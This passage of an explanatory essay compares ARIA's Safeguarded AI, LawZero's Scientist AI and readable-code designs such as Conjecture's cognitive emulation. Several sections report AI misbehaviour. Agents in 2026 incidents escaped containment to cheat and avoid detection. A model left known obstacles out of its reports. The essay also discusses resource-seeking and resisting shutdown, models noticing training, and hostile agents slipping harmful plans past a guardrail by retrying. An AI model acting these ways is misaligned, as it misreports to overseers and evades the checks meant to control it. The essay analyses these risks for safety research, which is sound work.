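| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Route to wider safety | International agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Society becomes more resilient; timely agreement is "less likely" |
| Use of the £18 million | A non-profit machine learning organisation | Tools for writing and checking proofs |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
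| Source of the AI's proof-writing ability | Frontier models that the programme adapts | Mainly frontier models as companies improve them |

The tools are meant for many AI agents working at once. Existing proof software stores its work as text files for people to read and edit. Ammann wants a shared database that holds models, specifications and proofs as structured objects and can reject a new entry unless its proof passes the check. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which most business databases still use. ARIA has fully funded this part of the programme, which ends in late 2027.

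### What seL4 and HACMS proved

ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because formal verification has already worked there. Researchers proved that the code of the seL4 microkernel matches its specification. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. If an attacker takes over a helicopter's camera software, for example, seL4 can still keep the attacker out of the flight controls.

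DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested this approach in a programme called HACMS. Professional attackers tried to break into real vehicles running verified components, including seL4. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

These are strong precedents for secure software but weak ones for safe AI. seL4 is ordinary code that people wrote to be verifiable, and it contains no neural network. The proofs also concern what programs do inside a computer, where engineers designed nearly everything that matters. Engineers could keep attackers away from the controls without having to specify good flying or model the weather.

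Even this took a lot of work. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals puts the work on seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified program that translates C code into machine code, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. The programme depends on AI reducing the amount of work required, and language models can already write some verified programs without help.

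In May 2026, ARIA published a £20 million funding call. It wanted three to six teams to build verified security software and a separate team to attack it, in eight-week cycles. The builders would have six weeks to write and verify a component. The attackers, who could see all the work, would then have a week to break it. In the last week, the builders would study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA budgeted up to £200,000 per team for computing in each cycle.

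ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In December 2026 it was still accepting proposals for more building teams. The call set a start date of 1 September 2026, so the earliest teams could have completed at most two cycles by the end of the year. Most of the evidence on whether AI has made verification cheap enough will come in 2027.

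The attackers are there because a valid proof can still miss something. ARIA lists incomplete specifications, unforeseen routes of attack, and false assumptions about the parts of the computer outside the proof. In the call, ARIA also limits its claims to attacks that work purely by sending data to a system, which excludes tricking an employee, tampering with a supplier's software and measuring a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect verified software would not prevent most of that cost.

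### Can anyone model people, biology or harm?

The problems get much worse outside a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and point out that an accurate one would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe whichever they do. The limit on $d_t$ in the grid example works this way.

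But the list has to be long enough to include what people really do. If it allows every household to switch on every appliance at once, no controller can pass. If engineers use a tighter limit, they are predicting human behaviour after all. Grid operators have decades of demand data to help them choose that limit, but someone verifying an AI that gives political or medical advice to millions of people has no comparable data.

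Biology raises a different difficulty, because even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous. The answer also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues would infer those facts from data and leave generous room for error. That is reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on toxicology experiments, which have gaps. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favoured problems that scientists already understand in principle and can measure well. He wanted the difficulty to come from the number of interacting parts, as it does in a power grid. New drugs fit that description poorly.

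Andrew Dickson makes a more general objection in his 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of argument and offered three replies.

One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as in the formula above, so that a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty the modellers know about, but it does little for a cause of harm that never occurred to them, since they would also have to guess how likely they were to have missed something.

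They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because a dangerous AI would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. This shows only that parts of the world are predictable, and the programme needs more than that. A safety model has to cover every way in which the system could cause harm, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works. The AI might also make good predictions with a learned world model that nobody can read.

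Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can criticise them and watch for signs that they are no longer true. Bridge engineers, for example, made bridges much safer using simplified models and safety margins, without a complete description of any bridge. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Unlike a bridge, however, a capable AI under pressure to succeed might look for weaknesses in its engineers' assumptions.

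This reply overlooks that testing a system in its real surroundings exposes it to details nobody thought to model. Testing covers only a few cases, whereas verification covers infinitely many within a model, so it makes sense to do both, as ARIA's cybersecurity teams do.

Specifications have their own version of the problem. Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, so a robust definition of "harmful" would need an extremely detailed world model. Dalrymple's thesis proposes a definition that compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. Roughly, it requires

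$$\Pr(\text{harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing}) \le p$$

for every way of filling in what the model leaves open. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the controller. The comparison is sensible, but it leaves "harm" itself undefined. It also lets a controller pass by doing nothing, so engineers have to demand good performance separately. And mathematics cannot supply the acceptable risk $p$. ARIA funds social scientists to work on how the people affected could decide it.

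Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the specification to include neural networks for concepts that nobody can write down, such as whether a person is injured. Deep learning can capture such concepts, but the proof is then only as reliable as a network that nobody can fully inspect. This brings back part of the original problem, and more of it when the concepts are more human.

A specification has an advantage over the rewards that developers use in training. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, so the system gains nothing by going further. A controller that keeps the risk of a blackout below the limit has no reason to seize more power stations to lower it even more. This could reduce the pressure towards implicit agency, unless the controller's other goals restore it.

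### Building the replacement with frontier models

The 2024 plan already used frontier models as builders, but the programme would have adapted them itself. Now it mostly waits for AI companies to close the capability gap by making these models better at proofs. This saves money and lets a small programme benefit from much larger budgets. It also means the tools for making powerful AI safe will become good only after powerful AI exists and, most likely, after companies have deployed it.

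Ammann lists the risk among her open questions. The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can do depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

The proof checker gives some protection if they do not, because a hostile model could not get a false proof past a correct checker. It could, however, leave a type of harm out of a specification, set the limit on $d_t$ too low, or fail to find a proof that it was able to find. People are supposed to catch the bad assumptions, and Ammann is funding tools that would point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Some of that help would also come from AI, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports, and an auditor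 needs to hear about such obstacles.

The programme also helps the AI companies. Dalrymple told ARIA that they are eager for difficult new tasks to train on, and that the programme's free tools could provide them. A proof checker is a good source of training reward because a program has to be correct in all cases to pass, whereas a model can sometimes pass ordinary tests by exploiting their gaps. Dalrymple called the arrangement a "win-win". Such training should make AI-written software more reliable, but if it works, it also makes frontier models more capable, which raises the standard for any alternative that doesn't use them.

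Unlike the original thesis, Ammann's programme does not depend on rivals agreeing to wait. A power company can install a verified firewall, Dalrymple's 2025 example, whether or not other countries adopt gatekeepers. The firewall protects the company's network from a dangerous model but does not limit what that model does elsewhere.

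## Scientist AI: a network trained only to predict

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is developing it under the scientific direction of Yoshua Bengio, whose earlier work helped establish deep learning. Its core is still a neural network that learns by gradient descent, but LawZero wants to train the network only to predict what is true given the evidence, rather than first to imitate people and then to earn rewards.

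*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous network, whereas Safeguarded AI calls for a proof about what a finished system will do. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

### How training can create unplanned goals

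Bengio and colleagues trace much of the danger of advanced AI to implicit agency, and they think current training encourages it in two ways. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate human writers, who have goals such as persuading a reader or staying alive, and a network that imitates them well may acquire these goals too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers that raters like. If raters like flattery, the network learns to flatter, and an answer that only seems right to them earns the same reward as one that is right.

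Flattery is a mild case. More money and computing power help with almost any goal, and a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. Many theorists therefore expect capable goal-directed systems to seek resources and resist shutdown. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points to the hacking incidents of 2026, in which agents also escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Because companies train such agents to complete tasks, the incidents are better evidence about the effects of rewards than about the effects of imitating human drives.

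LawZero's researchers divide agency into the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. On its research page, LawZero describes Scientist AI as an attempt to limit the first two while increasing the third. The main dispute is whether intelligence can grow very far without goals.

### Keeping "someone claimed X" apart from "X"

Before training, a program rewrites ordinary text, code and measurements as true statements. It presents direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts. It presents almost everything else as a record that someone said something, with the source, place of publication and date. For example, a sentence in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ about the Earth constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the FAQ stated this in 2025, and the record is true although the claim is false. Greetings and matters of taste are handled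 the same way, so "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said hello. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation.

Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, training also makes the network estimate the probability that X is true. Nobody supplies the correct answer, so the network has to work out how well X, if true, would explain the records.

Suppose the claim is that a food additive causes headaches, and that it starts with a probability of 0.1. A website would publish the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Once the site has published it, Bayes' rule gives

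$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.2}\approx 0.31.$$

The probability rises to 0.64 if a second site reaches the same conclusion independently, but stays at 0.31 if that site copied the first. An ordinary language model learns mainly that websites often say the additive causes headaches, and becomes more likely to repeat the claim.

The same rewriting is supposed to keep human goals out of the network. An ordinary language model learns to reproduce a sentence such as "I must not let them shut me down" in the right context. In the rewritten data, the sentence is evidence about whoever wrote it, and the network learns to explain why they wrote it.

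Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no algorithm for it. Writing one is difficult because the program has to classify an enormous amount of text, including jokes, novels and quotations inside quotations. Scientific papers are a particular problem because a table of measurements could count as direct observation or only as the researchers' claim to have measured something. The difference matters if they made the numbers up. Treating the table as a claim is safer, but if the program does this too often, the network has few facts to learn from. If engineers use a language model to do the rewriting, its mistakes also become part of the evidence.

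### The Predictor and the Explainer

The network at the centre of the system is called the Predictor. A user gives it a context $x$ and a statement $y$, and it returns $Q(y\mid x)$, its estimate of how probable $y$ is. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the fixed dataset of $n$ rewritten records and $P_0$ is the prior, the set of probabilities held before seeing any data. The prior covers a huge range of possible explanations of how the world works and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so the Predictor learns to approximate it.

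In this framework, a Predictor is "honest" if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. It can also accurately predict what liars and schemers will do without deceiving anyone itself.

A second trained model, the Explainer, helps with difficult questions by proposing hypotheses, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will fail in the next storm. The Explainer might propose that the steel has corroded. The Predictor might then estimate the probability of corrosion at 0.3, and the probability of failure at 0.2 with corrosion and 0.01 without. The overall probability of failure is $0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.01=0.067$. In practice the system would sample many sets of hypotheses and average the results.

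The hypotheses are in ordinary language, so a person can read them along with the answer. They resemble a chain of thought, except that each statement has a probability and the final answer is calculated from those probabilities. A convincing explanation that does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. This makes the network's reasoning easier to check, but its weights are as hard to interpret as before. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements.

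### Training that ignores consequences

The safety argument depends on consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or might cause, once people use them. This requirement applies to the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep.

The Scientist AI proposal rules out reinforcement learning that favours some future states of the world over others. Developers could not reward answers because users approve of them, or because an agent acting on them completes a purchase or wins a customer. They also could not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best. They could still train the Predictor to answer questions about consequences, such as whether a drug would harm a patient. They could also add the results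 of earlier answers to the dataset for a later training run, as long as they treat those results as ordinary records for the Predictor to explain.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can cause harm because some forecasts change the events they are about. Suppose that if an AI announces a 99% chance that a bank will fail, depositors panic and the chance becomes 99%. If it announces 5%, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. Both forecasts are correct, but the 99% forecast scores better because the outcome is more predictable. Its average log loss is 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the 5% forecast. Training that scored released forecasts would therefore push the AI towards causing bank failures.

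Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, so it never receives this feedback. The Predictor can predict the effect of each announcement. Separate code chooses between the consistent forecasts using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of the future that leaves the past alone and swaps only outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails in tomorrow's coin tosses. If $\sigma Q$ is the Predictor after the same relabelling, a consequence-invariant objective $J$ satisfies

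$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)\quad\text{for every such }\sigma.$$

An objective that favoured Predictors whose answers led to more heads would fail this test, because the swap would turn those heads into tails.

The formal property gives incomplete protection. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would have to steer to −5. The Predictor can still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The real world may have few exact symmetries of this kind that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the informal rule needs more work.

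Consequences could also affect the design between training runs. If LawZero changed its method whenever customers disliked the answers, it would slowly select for answers that customers like. The requirement applies only to a single training run, so avoiding this would depend on how LawZero makes decisions.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

A layer of ordinary code, the scaffold, handles everything outside the network, including searches and other tools. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm $H$ is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if

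$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{answer})-\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{no answer})\ \ge\ \alpha .$$

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.002 if the system gives the answer and 0.001 if it doesn't. The log-odds are about −6.21 and −6.91, so the excess is about 0.69. The system withholds the answer if the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.5 and releases it if $\alpha$ is 1.

When harm is rare, log-odds measure relative changes in its probability. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives the same excess, 0.69, as a rise from 50% to 67%. A single threshold therefore treats very different increases in the probability of harm alike, and engineers would probably want different thresholds for different harms.

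Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raised the log-odds by 0.4, each would stay below a threshold of 0.5. Together they could raise the log-odds by 4, which takes a probability of 0.001 to about 0.05. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment, and suggest keeping a risk budget that each release reduces. They leave the details to future work.

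The rule assumes that giving no answer is safe. That is reasonable when someone asks how to grow a virus, but less so when a doctor needs to know a dose in an emergency. People must also decide what counts as $H$. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training.

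### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor with a hidden aim could get past it by underestimating the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would usually have to do this many times in a coordinated way to cause a serious disaster. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of $H$ above the threshold for the whole deployment, compared with never answering.

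They then imagine all the Predictors that random starting weights could produce, and group them by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. At every stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C\times R .$$

If at most one in a million Predictors in each group were dangerous, and training made the dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the risk would be at most one in a thousand.

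The proof takes only a few lines, and the difficult question is whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because so many errors have to coincide. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, each after 100 replies that the guardrail should have blocked. If the guardrail had a 1% chance of misjudging each reply, and the errors were independent, the probability of it misjudging all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this as an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

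It would be very optimistic to assume that a neural network's errors are independent. One misunderstanding, such as failing to recognise emotional dependence as a harm, could make the network wrong about all 10,000 replies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate can fail if the dangerous errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

The case for a small $C$ rests on consequence invariance. If training never receives information about which Predictors cause harm, it can favour dangerous ones only through accidental correlations with accuracy or other features visible in training. This is a good reason to expect less pressure towards dangerous behaviour than in reinforcement learning, but it does not give a value for $C$, and much of the argument depends on that value. Random networks almost never predict well, so the share of dangerous ones among them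 is a poor guide to the share among the accurate Predictors that training finds.

The argument also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm, and that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, even after many answers. The probabilities in the theorem come from that posterior, not from the real world, so they don't account for dangers that the data don't reveal.

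Bengio and colleagues state that their work does not cover misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through specially written queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the main exclusions but says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That claim is too strong, because a very accurate Predictor could give better help to a criminal, and it could refuse useful answers if the guardrail's threshold were low.

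### Objections and possible tests

One worry is that a system trained to predict accurately would adopt accuracy as a goal, and would then seek computing power or make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards such behaviour, since changing the world cannot reduce the error on a fixed dataset. This is a good answer to the concern that training itself would push the system towards such behaviour. It is less reassuring about a goal that arises by accident, because an internal process that pursues something happens to predict well. For that case they rely on the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

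A related objection is that the ideal posterior could itself be misleading. In his 2016 essay "What does the universal prior actually look like?", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a prior favouring short descriptions could give weight to strange hypotheses in which intelligent beings choose the predictions. Such beings could predict accurately until they gained influence, then mislead whoever relied on them. Bengio and colleagues reply that questioning the Predictor should reveal a malicious agent in its explanations, and that giving such an agent significant probability would raise the posterior's estimates of harm. This reply works if the hypothesis describes the agent's harmful effects, but Christiano's beings would also choose the estimate of harm, and could choose a low one. If such a hypothesis dominated, training the network to match the posterior more closely would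 not help.

The network may also not understand a statement about the world as people intend it. Outside science and mathematics, most of the data consist of claims, so the network might learn to treat "X is true" as "people like these say X". Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact often explains claims, translations, measurements and contradictions more simply than a separate account of each speaker, though they describe this view as an assumption that needs testing. It seems right for some subjects, but a shared superstition can explain a thousand similar claims as simply as a shared fact can, and telling them apart requires direct measurements.

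Moral claims may not be true or false. The system can record that someone said torture is wrong without treating the claim itself as true or false. Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and say the system is not guaranteed to find moral truth.

They suggest several ways to test these assumptions. Researchers could ask the Predictor about pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim, then check whether its answers stay the same when the sentences are paraphrased or translated. Researchers could also train many networks from different starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. Finally, they could fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten data and compare its reasoning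 and safety with the original's.

One experiment on LawZero's research page tested current language models, not Scientist AI. Researchers altered a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a passage, either by switching off some of the values or by adding random noise, then asked it which sentence it had been reading at the time. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of alteration apart. Engineers have switched off values in this way during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about training that rewards models for how they behave under observation.

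### Could it match frontier models?

Bengio and colleagues argue that their objective preserves all the predictive ability that a language model gains from pretraining. The Predictor can estimate the probability of the statement "the next word in this text is 'cat'". If it does this for every possible next word, it reproduces a language model's predictions. They say it could do so in principle with the same architecture, data and computing power, but have not verified that current training methods achieve this.

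A frontier model can do much more than continue text, and companies use reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks. Scientist AI could learn some of the same skills in a different way. A program's output counts as a fact, so the Predictor could learn to judge whether a piece of code will work. The scaffold could then gather many proposed programs and use those judgments to keep the best.

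How well this works depends on whether the Predictor can judge unfinished work. Suppose a task requires 20 decisions in a row, and a proposer gets each one right half the time. Only about one complete attempt in a million will be right. If the Predictor can recognise a good decision at each step, the scaffold needs about 40 proposals in total. The Predictor may often be able to do this for a mathematical proof. It would be much harder for a research project, where a poor early choice shows up months later. Reinforcement learning on results is useful for such projects because it can strengthen good early choices without anyone knowing why they were good.

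Gwern Branwen made a broader case against passive systems in his essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). He argued that agents are more useful because they can act, and become more intelligent because they can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can do these things by explicit rules, and that a learned component may choose searches if its measure of success is better prediction. This recovers only part of the advantage, because an agent that learns directly from its results can adapt its whole way of working to a task, while the scaffold has to rely on rules and on components with a narrower aim.

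Giving the scaffold more freedom would bring back some of the danger. If the scaffold searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted result, the complete system is an agent, even though the Predictor is not. The search will also tend to find plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates, because those plans look better than they are. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work, and LawZero says it is now researching this.

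Cost is another disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues say the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, as ordinary developers' systems can, because it needs to learn from contextualised data. LawZero's first plans seem to have been less strict. When it launched in 2025, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero would use open-source models to train its system. Training from scratch means paying for pretraining as well as for rewriting the data, and each difficult answer then requires many runs of the network to evaluate the Explainer's hypotheses. Scientist AI could plausibly compete first at forecasting and at judging other systems' work, but there is little reason yet to expect it to match frontier models at working independently.

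### Serving first as a guardrail

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI to monitor existing models before it can replace them. An AI agent would propose an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and the Predictor would estimate the risk of harm. If the risk were too high, the scaffold would block the action. The agent's network architecture and training objective would stay the same, so Scientist AI would replace only the monitor.

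That could still be a considerable improvement. When a company uses one ordinary language model to watch another, the monitor may share the other model's unplanned goals. It might approve a dangerous action because it is biased towards the agent or expects a reward for approving it. A Predictor without goals would have no such motive. It could also be useful even if it were poor at writing software, as long as it could recognise dangerous software.

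According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. The capability gap is therefore a problem here too, because LawZero would need to keep up with every major improvement in frontier models. A somewhat weaker monitor might be adequate for simple actions with wide safety margins, but it would block more harmless work, giving customers a reason to turn it off.

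The safety bound is also least helpful here, because it concerns a Predictor that develops dangerous aims by itself. A hostile agent would look for mistakes in a Predictor that has no such aims, and it could try again after each refusal. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If errors were independent, an agent that submitted 2,000 harmful plans would have an 86% chance of getting at least one approved. Limits on repeated attempts and human review of refusals would help, but they are separate from the mathematics of Scientist AI.

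A guardrail could also delay the replacement it is meant to lead to. If it works, companies can use powerful agents with less risk, and governments have less reason to insist on another kind of AI. If it only appears to work, companies may deploy agents they would otherwise have held back. On the other hand, supplying guardrails would give LawZero experience and evidence from real use, which it would not get if it waited until its own system matched a frontier model.

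### Funding and computing power

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the starting sum at $40 million, which is about the same amount if the Canadian publication means Canadian dollars. LawZero's backers include, according to TRT World, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology; the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn; and Schmidt Sciences, a research body founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The 2026 safety paper also acknowledges support from ARIA and CIFAR.

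The first funding was for showing that the method works. Bengio said he would then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. Governments responded before he had published results from a working system. In July 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, donated computing resources. LawZero (2026) said it would use them to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI.

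On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (slightly more than C$160 million), according to *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* by the Polish news channel TVN24. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

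In the announcement by LawZero (2026), ministers from both countries stress technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign AI, as well as safety. This goal gives them a reason to keep funding the project even if Scientist AI turns out only moderately safer than its competitors. It could also lead them to push for a capable national product before the safety questions are answered. LawZero says its non-profit structure protects it from market and government pressure, though governments are now by far its largest known funders.

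The new commitment is roughly seven times the original funding and should pay for serious tests of contextualisation and of the Predictor, but it is much smaller than the budgets of the companies whose models LawZero hopes to monitor. In November 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported that Bengio wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. LawZero's plan to supply guardrails does not depend on such a halt, though a halt would give it time to close the capability gap.

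## Building AI as readable, verified code

Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI both build the deployed system around a neural network that nobody can read. Some researchers would rather deploy ordinary code, which people can read, test piece by piece and in some cases prove correct. Nearly all of them would still use neural networks to write the code, and several would keep small networks inside it for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a petal in a photograph.

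### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up, spent about three years on a version of this idea. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in 2022, mostly with people from EleutherAI, a group that had built some of the first openly available language models. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) lists Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried among the company's investors.

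Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company wanted to write down the steps of human reasoning and have software follow them, rather than simulate neurons. It used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, and its engineers were to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was. Similarly, the programming language Rust requires programmers to mark any code that escapes its usual memory checks with the word "unsafe".

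Suppose a company wants software to handle hotel bills. A typical AI agent reads the bill and the expenses policy and answers "approve". In the kind of system Conjecture had in mind, a small language model would copy the city, dates and amount from the bill. Ordinary code would then look up the nightly limit, multiply it by the number of nights and compare the total with the bill. If the bill was too high, the system would pass it to a manager. An employee who disagreed with the result could see whether the software had misread the bill or applied the wrong limit. The language model would still be opaque, but it could not approve a payment.

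Conjecture also wanted to limit what its systems could do. Laws, audits and management already work tolerably well on people, so an AI with human-like abilities and human-like failures should fit into the same institutions. Under Conjecture's proposed test, one should be able to replace a person in any plan with a cognitive emulation without changing much. The test covers skill but not speed or numbers. No audit department has had to deal with an emulated accountant that can file a million claims overnight, even if it handles each claim as a person would. Conjecture accepted that malicious or careless users could still do great harm.

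A bigger difficulty is that people often can't explain how they think. Conjecture itself counts much of human intuition as Magic. A strong chess player may reject a move because the position "looks bad", and someone who emulates the player has to leave that judgment to a neural network. Readable code handles most of the hotel bill task, but in chess or scientific research it could end up as a wrapper around a network that makes all the important decisions.

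### What Conjecture built

According to *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024), by February 2024 the company had grown from 7 people to 20 and had trained its own language models. That December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) divided the remaining work into five phases.

The first, infrastructure, already existed as Tactics, an online platform that let a developer call a language model in a single line of code and turn the result into a working service. The second was CTAC, a programming language for mixing ordinary instructions with requests to a model. Leahy and Alfour called it an early proof of concept. They wanted CTAC to track uncertainty through a whole program and to turn the record of a successful run into a routine that other programs could reuse.

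The third phase was to combine many small routines without losing track of them, and the fourth was to control what the language models learn. Developers would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model generalised from it, and undo the change if the model had picked up something unwanted. In the most ambitious version, they would start from an "empty" language model, which has learned patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. This would change the training data and procedure but keep gradient descent. Leahy and Alfour wrote that a true empty model was too expensive for them, so they worked on adjusting existing models instead. The fifth phase was cognitive emulation itself, and their account of it is mostly aspirational.

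Conjecture did not get that far. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand collection of his views, links a change of direction in 2025 to limited funding and commercial competition. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

One objection to such plans is that they started too late. Conjecture announced its proposal weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and described it from the start as a slower path to general AI. While the company worked on it, the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks grew about 180-fold. Even people who like readable designs have suggested that such designs would need a pause in large training runs to have a chance to mature. The objection is strong against a 20-person company that hopes to win customers from OpenAI, but weaker against the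 method itself, because better language models also make the modules easier to write.

### Constructability

In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, built a plan called "constructability" on that last point. When the system makes a mistake, a language model proposes a change to the system's source code, whereas ordinary training would adjust the weights. Automatic tests, simulations and reviewers examine the change, and the developers accept it only if it is readable and works. Large software projects already grow through such proposals, which programmers call pull requests.

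A small example is a shop that uses a neural network to spot refund requests among its emails. To replace the network, a language model writes a rule that flags any message containing "refund" or "money back". The developers run both on 1,000 labelled messages, 200 of which really ask for a refund, and the language model proposes changes based on the rule's mistakes. The results might look like this:

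| Version | Requests found (of 200) | Other messages wrongly flagged (of 800) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 190 | 24 | 96.6% |
| First rule | 150 | 40 | 91.0% |
| Ignores "thanks for the refund" and similar phrases | 150 | 12 | 93.8% |
| Adds "charged twice" and "sending it back" | 176 | 18 | 95.8% |

Suppose the model then proposes to flag every message in capital letters because that happens to help on this sample. A reviewer can see that the pattern is a coincidence and reject the rule, whereas a network might learn the same shortcut without anyone noticing. But the last few requests are hard to catch because messages like "I expect you to put this right" have no obvious keyword, and each new rule finds fewer of them than the one before. The last 0.8 points may not matter for a shop, but a chatbot's work consists almost entirely of such cases.

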